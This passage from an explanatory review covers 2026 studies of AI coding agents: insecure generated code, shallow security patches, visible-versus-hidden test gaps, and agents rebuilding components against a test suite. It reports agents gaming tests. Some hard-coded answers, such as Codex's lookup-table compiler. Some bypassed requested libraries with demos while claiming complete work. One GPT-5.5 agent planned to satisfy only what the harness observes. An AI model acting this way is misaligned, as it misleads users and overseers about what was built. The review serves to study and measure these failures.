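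Security has improved, but Lagonsin reports correctly that it has not kept pace with coding ability. In SWE-agent, 11.8% of Claude 4 Sonnet's solutions were both working and secure, so on Lagonsin's reading the newer models were two to three times as likely to write such a solution. The comparison is rough, because Kabanov apparently used an earlier set of 200 SusVibes tasks. If that set still had security tests that the experts later revised or dropped for being too strict, his figures are slightly too low.

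Someone who accepts any code that passes the functional tests may be worse off with the newer models, though. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 45% of requests ended in code that worked but had the security hole, and most of the other failures were visible because the feature didn't work. With the newer models, between 47% and 71% of requests end in working code with the hole. Functional tests used to catch a good deal of insecure code because it also didn't work, but better models fail those tests less often.

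Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), published later in July, puts the average security pass rate at 56% over more than 100 models and describes progress as stalled. Veracode sells security tools, and its test is much narrower. According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model completes a single function prone to one of four well-known weaknesses, and Veracode's own scanner then checks the code for that weakness. The 56% figure is also an average over every model since the programme began, so it is a poor guide to the best current ones.

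### Security patches that stop the exploit and leave the flaw

When agents repair vulnerabilities, the test is usually a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw and typically crashes the program. Many evaluations count a patch as a success if that input no longer causes a crash. GenProg's patch for the nullhttpd web server, which disabled POST requests, would meet this standard.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. A compiler translates the Ruby code, and a virtual machine runs the result. If a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler is supposed to pack them into an array. Because of a wrong constant, it did not do this for one kind of assignment with exactly 15 arguments. The virtual machine still handled the call as if the arguments had been packed, so it treated the first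 argument as the array and read memory it should not have accessed.

The developers corrected the constant in the compiler. An agent instead added a check where the crash occurred that stopped the virtual machine if the value wasn't an array. The proof of concept no longer crashed, but other routines in the virtual machine read arguments the same way without this check, so a similar assignment to an array still triggered the fault. If the first argument was an array, the check passed and the program silently ran with the wrong arguments.

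Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to catch patches like this one. It has 213 tasks from 32 projects in C and C++. They moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the code and altered the surrounding lines, because about a quarter of agents' patches on an existing benchmark closely resembled the developers' published fixes. They then judged each patch in three stages:

| Check | Pass rate of the top three agents |
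|---|---|
| The supplied input no longer crashes the program | above 97% |
| Other crashing inputs for the same flaw no longer do either | 75–82% |
| The program also behaves properly on harmless inputs | roughly half |

In the last stage, the patched program had to pass the project's unit tests and match the results of a reference patch that Shen and colleagues had checked by hand. Like PatchDiff, this stage uses one fix as the oracle, so it may reject some patches over harmless differences. The drop between the first two rows doesn't depend on this comparison. About a fifth of the patches stopped one attack but let through another on the same flaw.

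Researchers at Northwestern University found a similar gap with tests from the projects themselves. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) collects 112 security bugs from 84 projects, along with the tests that developers added when they fixed them, and treats those tests as a record of what the developers intended. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash for about 90% of the bugs but passed the developers' tests for only about 61%. In one PHP bug, a patch could raise an error whenever the inputs looked unusual. That prevented the crash and passed all of PHP's existing tests, but it broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle.

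The benchmark itself caused some of the failures. One agent's correct fix counted as a failure because a test the agent had written clashed with the developers' test file. Instructions for building and testing the code raised success on the C and C++ bugs by 20 points, so a low score can reflect the benchmark's setup as well as the agent's ability.

### The dispute over FLAWED

The most widely reported, and most contested, figures on AI-written security patches come from *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, who worked for the password-manager company 1Password. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches for six serious vulnerabilities under various instructions, some of them deliberately misleading. Each vulnerability needed changes in several places, and all six became public between March and May 2026, too recently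 for the models to have learned the fixes in training. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the official fix.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that, of the patches left after exclusions, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly, 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed what the program did, and 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. The share of clean fixes was 31% when the models had correct information about the flaw and 15% when they had wrong information. More than a third of the patches that counted as fixes were fragile. For a flaw in Spring AI that let an attacker's text run as code, both language models often disabled certain characters in the text. The proper fix was to replace the component that ran the text with a restricted one.

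The security firm Trail of Bits objected that some prompts had ordered the wrong fix or forbidden testing. Wheeler recounts in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* that the firm also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit, though it acknowledged that blocking an exploit is not a full repair. Hussain (2026) points out in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that Trail of Bits had been OpenAI's partner in a patching project and had previously employed all the FLAWED researchers.

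The grading is a more serious weakness. The two models that wrote the patches also graded them. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique, cites an admission in the paper that the graders missed most of the defects they were meant to catch. If so, the 26.0% is unreliable, but it is more likely to be too high than too low for these prompts. PatchBench is the better guide to agents that have good information and are free to test.

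People who read the patches have also found many that passed automatic checks but were wrong. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* cites an earlier study in which Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly fixed 33 of 63 vulnerabilities from a competition. In that study, about 38% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Team Atlanta, which took part in the competition, reports steady progress since then.

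### Tasks chosen because people failed

SusVibes includes a feature only if a human developer once got its security wrong, so the 79.3% figure doesn't measure how often agents' code is vulnerable in general. It also can't show that agents are worse than people, because the original developers would score zero on these tasks by construction. PatchBench leaves out flaws that a programmer would fix where the program crashes, and FLAWED includes only complex flaws, so failure rates on both are also higher than they would be for typical bugs.

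The selection is less reassuring than it might seem. Real projects shipped these mistakes, and many of the fixes had been public for years, which should have made the tasks easier for the models. Even rare traps matter, because an attacker may need only one hole. Suppose that one feature in 50 contains a trap like those in SusVibes, and that an agent falls into it three times out of four. Only 1.5% of features would be vulnerable, but an application with 100 features would have a 78% chance of containing at least one hole.

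Audits of finished software avoid this kind of selection. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined 200 publicly deployed applications built with Claude Code or Lovable and found 1,186 vulnerabilities, about six per application. The holes therefore aren't confined to tasks chosen for their security risks, though the count alone doesn't show whether human programmers would have left fewer.

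### Security tests are partial too

The SusVibes security tests check only for the flaw that the developers fixed. A solution can pass all of them and still have a different hole, so the true share of secure solutions may be below 11.8%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the tests may be insufficient. Many flaws have no test at all. The developer of *cve bench*, a small collection of patching tasks, planned to use maintainers' security tests but found that many fixes came without any, so he or she had Claude Sonnet write them instead.

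More tests help most when the flaw makes the program crash. A fuzzer, a tool that automatically generates large numbers of inputs, can then search for further attacks without knowing the right output for any of them, because every crash is a fault. Shen and colleagues used fuzzing to get the extra inputs that brought the top agents down from 97% to around 80%. Zhao and colleagues suggest using fuzzing for SusVibes too, and including security tests in the training reward.

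The download function doesn't crash when it returns the password file, so to test it in the same way, somebody has to state a rule, such as that it must never return a file from outside `/srv/public`, and then generate file names that might break it. If the generator produces only plain chains such as `../../../etc/passwd`, and no disguised ones like `....//`, the version that deletes `../` will pass every time.

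## Scores on visible tests and on unseen ones

An agent can usually run the visible tests many times, keeping each change that raises its score. After enough rounds, the visible score can greatly overstate how well the code works, even if the agent never edits a test or copies an answer. Three benchmarks from 2026 measured this gap by also scoring the finished code on hidden test cases.

### How honest revision fits code to its tests

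A revision can raise the visible score by improving the program in general or by fitting some peculiarity of the visible cases. The leap-year rule with 1000 in it did the second, since it fixed 1900 but broke 2400. An agent that sees only the total score keeps both kinds of revision.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let $g$ be a revision's effect on the score in general, and $e$ its additional effect on the visible cases alone. Suppose both vary around zero, independently and with normal distributions, and the agent keeps a revision whenever $g + e > 0$. Of the average visible gain from the revisions it keeps, the share that also appears on unseen cases is

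$$\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of the two effects. If they are equal, half the gain carries over. With only a few visible cases, peculiarities count for more, and if $\sigma_e$ is twice $\sigma_g$, only a fifth carries over. The share also falls as the agent runs out of general improvements, because the visible score can keep rising on peculiarities alone.

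### Two examples and six unseen cases

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers or one that answers questions from a database. In ten of the 25 tasks, the coding agent started from an empty folder with written requirements and two example cases. It could submit its work up to ten times, and each time it got a score and comments on its results for the examples. Wang and colleagues then ran the finished agent on six unseen cases, which also covered stated requirements that the examples left out. A language model, not a unit test suite, graded each result out of 100 against a rubric. But the coding agent was in the same position as one with a visible test suite, since it could measure its work only on the two examples.

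Five models attempted each of the ten tasks. The 50 products averaged 11.2 on the unseen cases, and 20 of them scored zero. The eleven that had scored at least 90 on the examples by the end of development averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases, so a near-perfect score on the examples did not indicate a better product.

Execution failures partly explain this. A product scored zero on a case if it crashed, ran out of time or produced no readable output, and 157 of the 270 executions that left a trace (58%) failed in one of these ways. Nearly half of the failures were crashes within one second, typically because the product could not parse its input or tried to install software in a read-only folder. Most of these instant crashes came from Qwen3.6, the lowest-scoring model, which also accounts for eight of the 20 zeros. The failures lowered the average considerably, but the published scores imply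 that even the other 113 executions averaged only about 27 out of 100.

The two causes can't be fully separated, because fitting a product to its examples can make it crash on anything else. Qwen3.6's database product checked for phrases from the two example requests and ran queries written for them. Its score on the examples climbed from 38 to 99 and ended at 96. On five of the six unseen requests, it stopped after a hundredth of a second with the message "Unknown case type: None", and on the sixth it queried a table that did not exist. All six count as execution failures, but hard-coding, a form of gaming, caused them.

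In a follow-up, another model rebuilt all ten products, and each case was given two and a half times as long to run. No execution reached the time limit, and the share of executions that failed to produce a valid result fell to one third. The products averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the unseen cases. If the failed executions all scored zero, the rest averaged about 47, still well below the score on the examples.

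The examples were still useful. On two of the tasks, Wang and colleagues varied the number of examples, with three attempts at each setting. Providing two examples instead of none raised the average score on unseen cases by 34 points for the paper translator and 29 points for a tool that makes slides. Providing four examples instead of two did not improve the translator's score and lowered the slide tool's from 33.5 to 15.2.

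Five other tasks come closer to the simple model, because the visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. The coding agent started with a working product and had up to five rounds to improve it, and the version with the best visible score was selected. Over 25 attempts, that version beat the original by 13.1 points on visible cases and by 1.8 on unseen ones. In 19 attempts it led the runner-up by at most one solved case, so luck probably decided many of the selections. In 14 attempts the coding agent also tailored the product to the visible cases. For a set of office tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote separate instructions for each category of visible task and chose among them by keyword. The product gained 59.4 points on the visible tasks and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

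### Whether the hidden cases are only harder

Hidden test cases may be harder than visible ones, so a gap between the two scores does not prove overfitting. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to distinguish overfitting from a difference in difficulty. Their benchmark has 26 long engineering tasks, and 14 models attempted each one eight times. Scores run from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for an estimate of the best attainable result, with no pass mark. For 21 tasks, Cole and colleagues scored every final submission on both the visible and the hidden cases with the same formula, and the visible scores were 18 points higher on average.

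One control is to measure the same gap for something that nobody fitted to the visible cases. In one task, agents improve a procedure that sizes the concrete frame of a building, aiming for the lowest cost that still satisfies the building code. The best-known designs for the same buildings served as a fixed reference. If $A$ is the agents' score and $R$ the reference's, the excess gap is

$$(A_{\text{visible}} - A_{\text{hidden}}) - (R_{\text{visible}} - R_{\text{hidden}}).$$

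If the hidden buildings are equally hard for everyone, both brackets grow by the same amount and the difficulty cancels out. For the six models compared, the excess was 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.187. About half of it was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. That half may only mean that agents fall further behind the reference on some sizes of building, in either set. The rest, about 0.05, is modest evidence of overfitting because the interval is so wide. The raw gap on this task was just 3.1 points across all 14 models, so a small raw gap doesn't rule out overfitting either.

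Because most tasks have no fixed reference to compare with, Cole and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how the hidden cases were chosen. The gap averaged 10.6 points where the visible and hidden cases came from the same distribution, and 23.8 where they differed by design. Two tasks in the second group required models that work on new machines or in new regions. Their gaps were 67 and 70 points, mostly because the new conditions were so different.

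In the MicroPython task, the visible and hidden programs were alike, but the scores on them still differed by 25 points. MicroPython is a version of Python for small devices, and the task was to make its interpreter run programs with fewer processor instructions without changing any output. GPT-6.1 Sol built shortcuts that sped up single practice programs instead of the interpreter, and it measured speed only on those programs. Each shortcut raised the visible score, so a loop that keeps any change that raises that score would keep it, even though the hidden programs needed a faster interpreter.

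Gemini 4 Argon went further on the same task. In seven attempts it hard-coded fast routes for particular functions in the public programs, and all seven failed the hidden checks. Cole and colleagues counted these as attempts to exploit the task, but they describe Sol's shortcuts as a failure to test widely enough. The two behaviours are similar but differ in how narrowly the shortcut applies and what the agent was trying to do. Across the whole benchmark, they found that agents tried to exploit the task in only 38 of 2,912 attempts (1.3%). They counted only cases where the agent's commands made its purpose clear, so the true number may be higher, but exploitation would have to be many times more common to explain an 18-point gap.

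More testing on the same cases did not help. Cole and colleagues took 192 finished submissions for two tasks and gave each another hour of work, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to validate every change on the visible cases. The validation instruction changed the hidden score by −0.1 points (95% interval −1.8 to 1.7). In 80 of the 92 continuations that ended with a worse submission than they started with, the visible score held steady or rose, so the agents were misled by following it.

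Visible scores still helped in choosing among finished attempts. Picking the best of eight by visible score gained 6.4 points on the hidden cases compared with picking at random, about half of what picking by hidden score would have gained. For software tasks, it gained only a third of what picking by hidden score would have, and 134 of 896 software attempts passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

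### Larger programs

The most quoted figure on how the gap grows comes from *SpecBench*, the benchmark of 30 systems-programming tasks, whose visible tests check one feature at a time and whose hidden tests combine the same features. The paper's body reports that the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grows by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, measured as the length of a reference implementation. The average gap also grew with size, but size is a loose predictor, with an $R^2$ of 0.21. The abstract gives the figure as 28 points and omits the percentile, and Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, repeats the abstract's figure as a statement about the gap in general.

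Deliberate exploits were rare, and most of the gap seems to come from honest failures to make features work together, although the paper calls all of it reward hacking. In the SQL database task, for example, agents often wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not find columns from a joined table.

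In the clearest exploit, Codex produced a C compiler that looked up stored answers instead of compiling. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table, which its own compiler used whenever it recognised a program. This version scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search procedure that chose among its versions discarded this better program because the lookup table had a higher visible score.

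Some of the gap may come from the greater difficulty of tests that combine features, rather than from gaming or overfitting. If a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it passes 95% of single-feature tests but only $0.95^4$, or about 81%, of tests that need four features at once. That makes a gap of 14 points without any fitting to the visible tests. Larger programs have more features to combine, so this could also explain part of the gap's growth with program size. SpecBench's reference implementations pass both suites, which shows that a program can pass the hidden tests. They can't serve the same purpose as the concrete designs, because a program that passes everything has no gap, however much harder the hidden tests are.

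Adding combined-feature tests to the visible suite cut the gap from 35 points to 9 in the SQL task, but widened it by 25 points in the C compiler task and hardly changed it in several others. Apparently, agents needed the extra tests in the SQL task, but in some of the other tasks they could not make the features work together even when the tests required it.

### What hidden tests catch and what they miss

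An agent may behave differently if it knows that hidden tests will judge its work. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each write a program that uses an error-prone transcript to identify which verses of the Quran someone recited. Each agent revised its program alone and kept a change only if an error score fell. Over three runs each, Codex averaged an error of 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078, but Codex's programs contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none.

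In a second experiment, Askarbekuly and colleagues added a hidden test set and told both agents about it. The hard-coding and Codex's large lead on the visible data both disappeared. Codex's programs still identified and divided the hidden recitations more accurately, with an error of 0.085 against Claude's 0.121, so its earlier memorizing had not been a sign of poor general code. The experiment doesn't show that the hidden set caused the change, because the researchers also isolated the runs from one another and stopped showing the expected answers when a case failed, which alone would make hard-coding more difficult.

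A hidden suite exposes overfitting to the visible tests only where the two suites differ. If one person writes both, both will lack any case that person didn't think of. In the program-repair experiments, the instructor's tests and the generated tests were useful checks on each other partly because they came from different sources.

A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision shows how large such a blind spot can be. Its developers tested it on more than 900 C programs from a suite that checks production compilers, and it passed them all. On SpecBench's compiler task, it then passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones. Nearly all the failures were among 61 tests that check whether the compiler rejects an invalid program, such as one that uses `break` outside a loop. The compiler accepted many of these programs because the original suite contained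 only valid ones. If SpecBench's hidden tests had also contained only valid programs, the hidden score would have been about as high as the visible one and would not have revealed the fault.

Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use. Cole and colleagues note that when an agent can query its final grader repeatedly, general improvement becomes hard to distinguish from fitting to the grader. This can happen even if the agent receives only a score. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a program, each right on 80% of the inputs it will meet but wrong on different ones, and scores them all on the same 100 hidden inputs. The scores will scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best will be about 89%. If the developer picks that version and reports its score, the reported score will be about 9 points too high, even though nobody saw the tests. On a fresh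 set of inputs, the same version would score about 80%.

The same selection can happen across a whole field when developers publish scores on one benchmark and keep the methods that raised them. Models can also learn a benchmark's answers more directly, from training data. They had memorized some of SWE-bench's reference patches, and a newer benchmark's hidden cases can enter training data in the same way once its creators release them. Cole and colleagues published all their tasks with a marker string in every file so that developers can filter them out of training data, but this protects the hidden cases only if developers use the filter.

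## Software rebuilt to pass a test suite

Hidden tests can expose code that works only on the visible cases, but only if they run the requested code. In the Microsoft experiment, Ma and colleagues asked agents for a reusable library, and several agents put the working code in a demo application instead. Their code would probably have passed more hidden tests of the same kind too.

The task was to rebuild an existing component, which removes much of the doubt about what the new code should do. A GitHub issue may not specify the correct behaviour, but anyone can run an existing program and see how it behaves. A vague request therefore probably didn't cause the failures.

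### A data table in two frameworks

Microsoft publishes a table component of about 5,800 lines for React, a framework for building web interfaces, and uses it in products such as Teams. Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns and move around with the arrow keys. Ma and colleagues asked agents to rebuild it in Angular, another web framework, as a library that other developers can import into their own applications. They asked for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out "monolithic demos".

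The 222 tests ran in a browser against a demo application that displayed the table. The original React version passes all of them. Agents with access to the suite could run it as often as they liked and see each test's name and result, but not its source.

The researchers used GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Each model made three attempts in each of three conditions. In the first, the agent had no access to the tests and had to check its work against the React version. In the second, it had access to the tests and was told to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, it had access without that warning and was told to stop when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

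The table gives the number of tests passed in each run. The number in brackets is how many of four library features the agent's demo handled by itself.

| Access to the tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 |
| With the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221 (3), 222 (3), 161 |
| Without the warning | 222, 222 (1), 222 (3) | 222 (3), 221 (4), 221 (3) |

Without the tests, all six runs produced real libraries, but 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours were missing or wrong. With access to the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In the other run, GPT-5.5 opened the suite's help page once, never ran a test, and stopped after about nine minutes with a library that scored 161.

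In seven of the 12 runs with access, the demo did at least one job that belonged to the library. But the tests also did a lot of good. In four of Claude's six runs, the demo used the library for all four features and passed everything, while Claude's libraries built without the tests averaged 177. In those four runs, the higher score came from a better library. Claude also worked much longer when it had the tests, for 65 to 221 minutes instead of 17 to 27, and ran the suite between 35 and 114 times. (Agents with access also received the original's example pages, which may account for some of the improvement.)

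### Disabling the library

Ma and colleagues examined the four features that have to keep track of something: row selection, sort order, column widths, and keyboard focus. For each feature, they checked whether the library had code for it and whether the demo called that code. Across the seven runs, demos handled 20 features themselves. For 12 of these, the library contained code that appeared to work, but the demo never called it. For the other eight, the library had no such code, or only code that drew the controls.

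To confirm that the 12 pieces of code were unused, the researchers disabled them. For column resizing, they made the library's function for setting a width do nothing, but kept its name and types so that the project still compiled. They then reran the 29 resizing tests. In one Claude run, 12 failed because the columns no longer changed width. In a GPT-5.5 run, all 29 still passed because the demo had its own resizing function and never imported the library's. Both runs had originally scored 222 out of 222.

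None of the 12 pieces of unused code affected the scores. As a further control, the researchers disabled keyboard navigation in two runs whose demos did use the library for it. Of the 34 navigation tests, 15 failed in one run and 7 in the other.

The check works like a mutation test, where an undetected fault usually means that the suite needs another case. Here, another browser test would not help, because the demo's own code could produce the expected result in that test too. The tester has to control the demo, for example by writing an application that imports the library and running the tests on that application.

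Ma and colleagues did this for the runs without test access, which required a separate application for each library. The task fixed the names of the table's visible parts, but the agents chose how to organise the code behind them. Three of the six libraries needed more than 300 lines of adapter code. A suite that imported the library by fixed names would avoid this work, but good libraries that used other names would fail it, just as patches without a `get_annotation` function failed the Pylint tests. The requester could prevent that by putting the names in the request.

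The harm to the requester varied among the seven runs. In four, the library had code for all four features, but the test suite never ran some of it. The unexecuted code may work, but the researchers report no separate test of it. In the other three, parts of the library did not exist. One of these was the GPT-5.5 run that produced only a single 1,758-line demo file.

All three of those runs came from the condition without the warning. Agents bypassed some of the library in five of the six runs without the warning and two of the six with it, so the warning may have helped. But the researchers changed other instructions at the same time, and a difference of three runs could easily be due to chance.

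The paper also reports no bypassed features in the runs without test access, but this comparison means little because the researchers wrote the demos for those runs and designed them to call the library. Agents without the tests did write library code for sorting, selection and resizing every time. One of Claude's libraries had no code for arrow-key navigation.

### What Claude's working libraries lacked

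Even the four Claude runs with fully used libraries left out things that Claude had included when it had no tests to run.

| | Claude without the tests (3 runs) | Claude with the tests (6 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Package manifest | all 3 | none |
| Files of its own unit tests | 10 or 11 per run | none |
| Strict type checking | all 3 | 1 |

The package manifest is a file that describes an Angular library so that a developer can publish it. Strict type checking makes the compiler reject more kinds of mistake. A maintainer would probably ask for both, along with unit tests, before accepting a library. The missing unit tests matter most, because the 222 browser tests belonged to the researchers and were not part of the finished project, so the next person to change the library would have no tests to run.

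Some of the loss came from a change of tools. Claude used Angular's standard project generator in all three runs without the tests, but mostly used Vite, a general-purpose build tool, when it had them. GPT-5.5 kept strict type checking in all nine of its runs because the project generator it used turned this on by default.

GPT-5.5 also wrote no unit tests in any of its six runs with access to the test suite, including the one in which it never ran the suite. Ma and colleagues argue that agents bypass the library because they run the tests, not merely because the tests are available. Availability alone may have been enough to keep GPT-5.5 from writing unit tests, but the evidence for this is a single run.

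### Dishonesty or incompetence

The paper offers two explanations for why the agents bypassed the libraries. Building a demo that uses the library is standard practice, which the agents should have known from their training. Either they knew that the tests were only a stand-in for the library and wrote for the tests anyway, which would show a lack of integrity, or they did not recognise the problem, which would show a lack of competence.

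The evidence for a lack of integrity is in what the agents wrote. In its ninth message, one GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its finished library had no code for selection, sorting or resizing. This was too early for the agent to have lost track of its instructions over a long session. In a run without the tests, the same model had described its goal as "reusable pieces rather than a demo", which suggests that it understood the difference. But such remarks do not reliably predict the result. In one run Claude also looked for "the minimum implementation needed" to satisfy the tests, yet it delivered a library that its demo used throughout.

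Ma and colleagues cite the agents' closing messages as evidence that the agents lacked competence. The agent that wrote the single demo file reported that it had delivered "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing". The researchers take the mismatch between messages like this and the code as a sign that the agent did not see what was missing. However, an agent that knew what was missing and wanted to hide it could have written the same message.

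Another of their examples is weaker than they suggest. A GPT-5.5 agent listed "selection/sort/sizing services" among what it had delivered, and it had written all three. But the demo never used them, so the 222 passes the agent reported in the same message were no evidence that the services worked.

The models' full reasoning was encrypted, so the researchers had only summaries and visible messages. They could learn more by asking an agent, after it finished, whether its library could sort a table in someone else's application. An agent that correctly answered no would have known about the gap when asked, but it might not have known before then.

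Whether these runs count as honest passes depends on how much of the task an agent has to attempt. No agent edited a test or stored an answer, and the demos do sort, select and resize. Ma and colleagues say that this is not reward hacking, because the tests' source was hidden and a correct library would pass all of them, so the agents had no faulty measure to exploit. But a suite can meet both conditions and still accept wrong work, and a project with no library scored 221 out of 222 on this one. *SpecBench* defines reward hacking more broadly, as working towards passing the tests while departing from the user's goal, which would probably include most of the seven runs.

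The four runs with complete but partly unused libraries are reasonably honest passes, because the agents wrote what the user requested. The single-file run hardly counts as an honest pass, because it contains no attempt at a library. The agent that planned to implement only what the harness could observe came close to gaming the checker, since it relied on a gap it apparently knew about.

### Checks that agents choose for themselves

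Ma and colleagues trace both the incomplete libraries and the bypassed ones to a weakness in what they call validation self-awareness, which means choosing a check that suits the product and running it without being told to. Agents without the browser tests wrote unit tests for separate pieces of code but did not try the table in a browser as a user would. One Claude agent considered doing so and decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic". Its library failed 33 of the 222 tests. The instructions had told it to build and test its components, but it chose a check that could not reveal these faults.

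*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reports the same weakness in a different setting. In 75.3% of failed runs, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a helper or stand-in instead. For example, an agent's new routine for merging data could pass the agent's own test while the live service kept running the old code. This resembles a demo that ignores the library, except that here the user saw the fault. The figure covers only failed runs, so it does not show how often agents skip such checks and still succeed.

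In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to a project in stages. When an agent finished a stage with all its own tests passing, the code passed the hidden tests for the new feature 52.7% of the time. After a stage that had failed, the rate fell to 24.5%. Some of these failures may be false rejections. In 18.1% of the failed stages, the hidden tests did not compile with the agent's code, most often because the two used different names or types.

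### One component and two agents

The Microsoft experiment shows that agents can pass nearly every test without delivering what the user requested, but it is too narrow to show how often this happens. It covers one component and one agent program, with three runs per model in each condition. The two models also differed, with GPT-5.5 bypassing part of the library in five of its six runs with access and Claude in two of six.

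The type of feature also seems to matter. Of the 11 demos that agents built in the runs with access, ten used the library's keyboard navigation, while many ignored its sorting and selection. The task told agents to write keyboard navigation as directives, which a developer attaches to parts of a page, and sorting and selection as services, which an application has to call. Agents may have used the directives because attaching one is easier than rewriting the behaviour. Ma and colleagues do not settle whether this is the reason, but if it is, a component built mostly from directives might have shown much less of the problem.

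The scores from the runs without test access are also less certain than the others, because they depend on demos the researchers wrote. The researchers found that one demo had supplied navigation that GPT-5.5's library lacked, and removing it lowered the score from 170 to 148. They estimate that the remaining errors affect one to eight tests per run, too few to explain the gap between these scores and the near-perfect ones in the other conditions.

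A larger experiment suggests that agents favour large, undivided files even when they can't see the test suite. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rebuild 200 programs, including the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. The agents received the finished program and its documentation, but no source code. They could run the original to see what it did, but they never saw the tests.

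The typical rebuilt program that passed at least 75% of the tests had three code files, compared with 15 in the original. For the four models the researchers examined more closely, the typical solution had 10–29% as many functions as the original, and its functions were longer on average. The tests compared only the programs' behaviour, so better structure did not improve a program's score.

These comparisons do not prove that the rebuilt programs were harder to maintain. The typical rebuilt program had 1,173 lines of code, compared with 3,068 in the original, and a shorter program needs fewer files. Some of the difference probably came from missing features, and some from the choice of language, since agents often used Python to rebuild programs originally written in more verbose languages. Yang and colleagues also left the design to the agents, whereas the Microsoft instructions specified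 a library.

### A C compiler written against existing suites

A compiler's tests run the compiler itself, so an agent cannot pass them by putting the work in a demo. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. They worked for two weeks without internet access, at a cost of just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of code. Each agent picked a problem, fixed it, merged its changes with the others' work and started again.

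The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried, including a demanding one from GCC, a widely used C compiler. It also compiled several large programs, including SQLite, FFmpeg and a version of Linux that could start on three types of processor.

The compiler also fell short of other parts of the request. Carlini had asked for an optimising compiler, but even with all its optimisations on, it produced less efficient code than GCC did with all optimisations off. It could not build every project. Its source code was reasonable but well below an expert's standard, even though he had assigned agents to remove duplicate code, criticise the design and improve performance.

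Carlini had also asked for a compiler with no dependencies. A PC processor starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage must fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for that stage, which Carlini describes as cheating. A test that checks only whether Linux starts will pass if GCC is installed. Removing GCC would reveal the dependency, just as disabling the library's code revealed which demos did not use it.

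Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback the agents received. He writes that the checker must be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". He collected good test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, and added tests when he saw the agents make new kinds of mistake. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks on every change. Unlike an agent with a fixed suite, these agents had a person correcting their target as they worked. He still warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done, when it rarely is.

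He needed a way to locate faults in the Linux kernel, a single enormous program. He had GCC compile most of the files and Claude's compiler compile the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault was probably in one of the files compiled by Claude's compiler, and the agents could narrow it down by giving more of those files to GCC. GCC was a trusted compiler and served as the oracle, so nobody had to work out expected results by hand.

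Lattner (2026), who started the LLVM project on which many current compilers depend, reviewed the source code in *The Claude C Compiler*. He thought the compiler was real progress, but he saw signs that the agents had aimed to pass tests instead of building general solutions. For example, C programs rely on system headers, files that describe the functions an operating system provides. Lattner found that the compiler apparently did not read these files and instead had the contents its tests needed built in. He predicted that it would not work well far beyond its test suite.

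Regehr (2026) tested this more directly. His research group had built Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random C programs to find faults in compilers. In an earlier trial by someone else, Claude's compiler had silently produced wrong results for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr shortened each failing YARPGen program to a few lines and had OpenAI's Codex fix the fault. Many of the faults involved conversions between signed and unsigned integers, and he considered them the kind of basic mistakes people make when they have not read the C standard closely.

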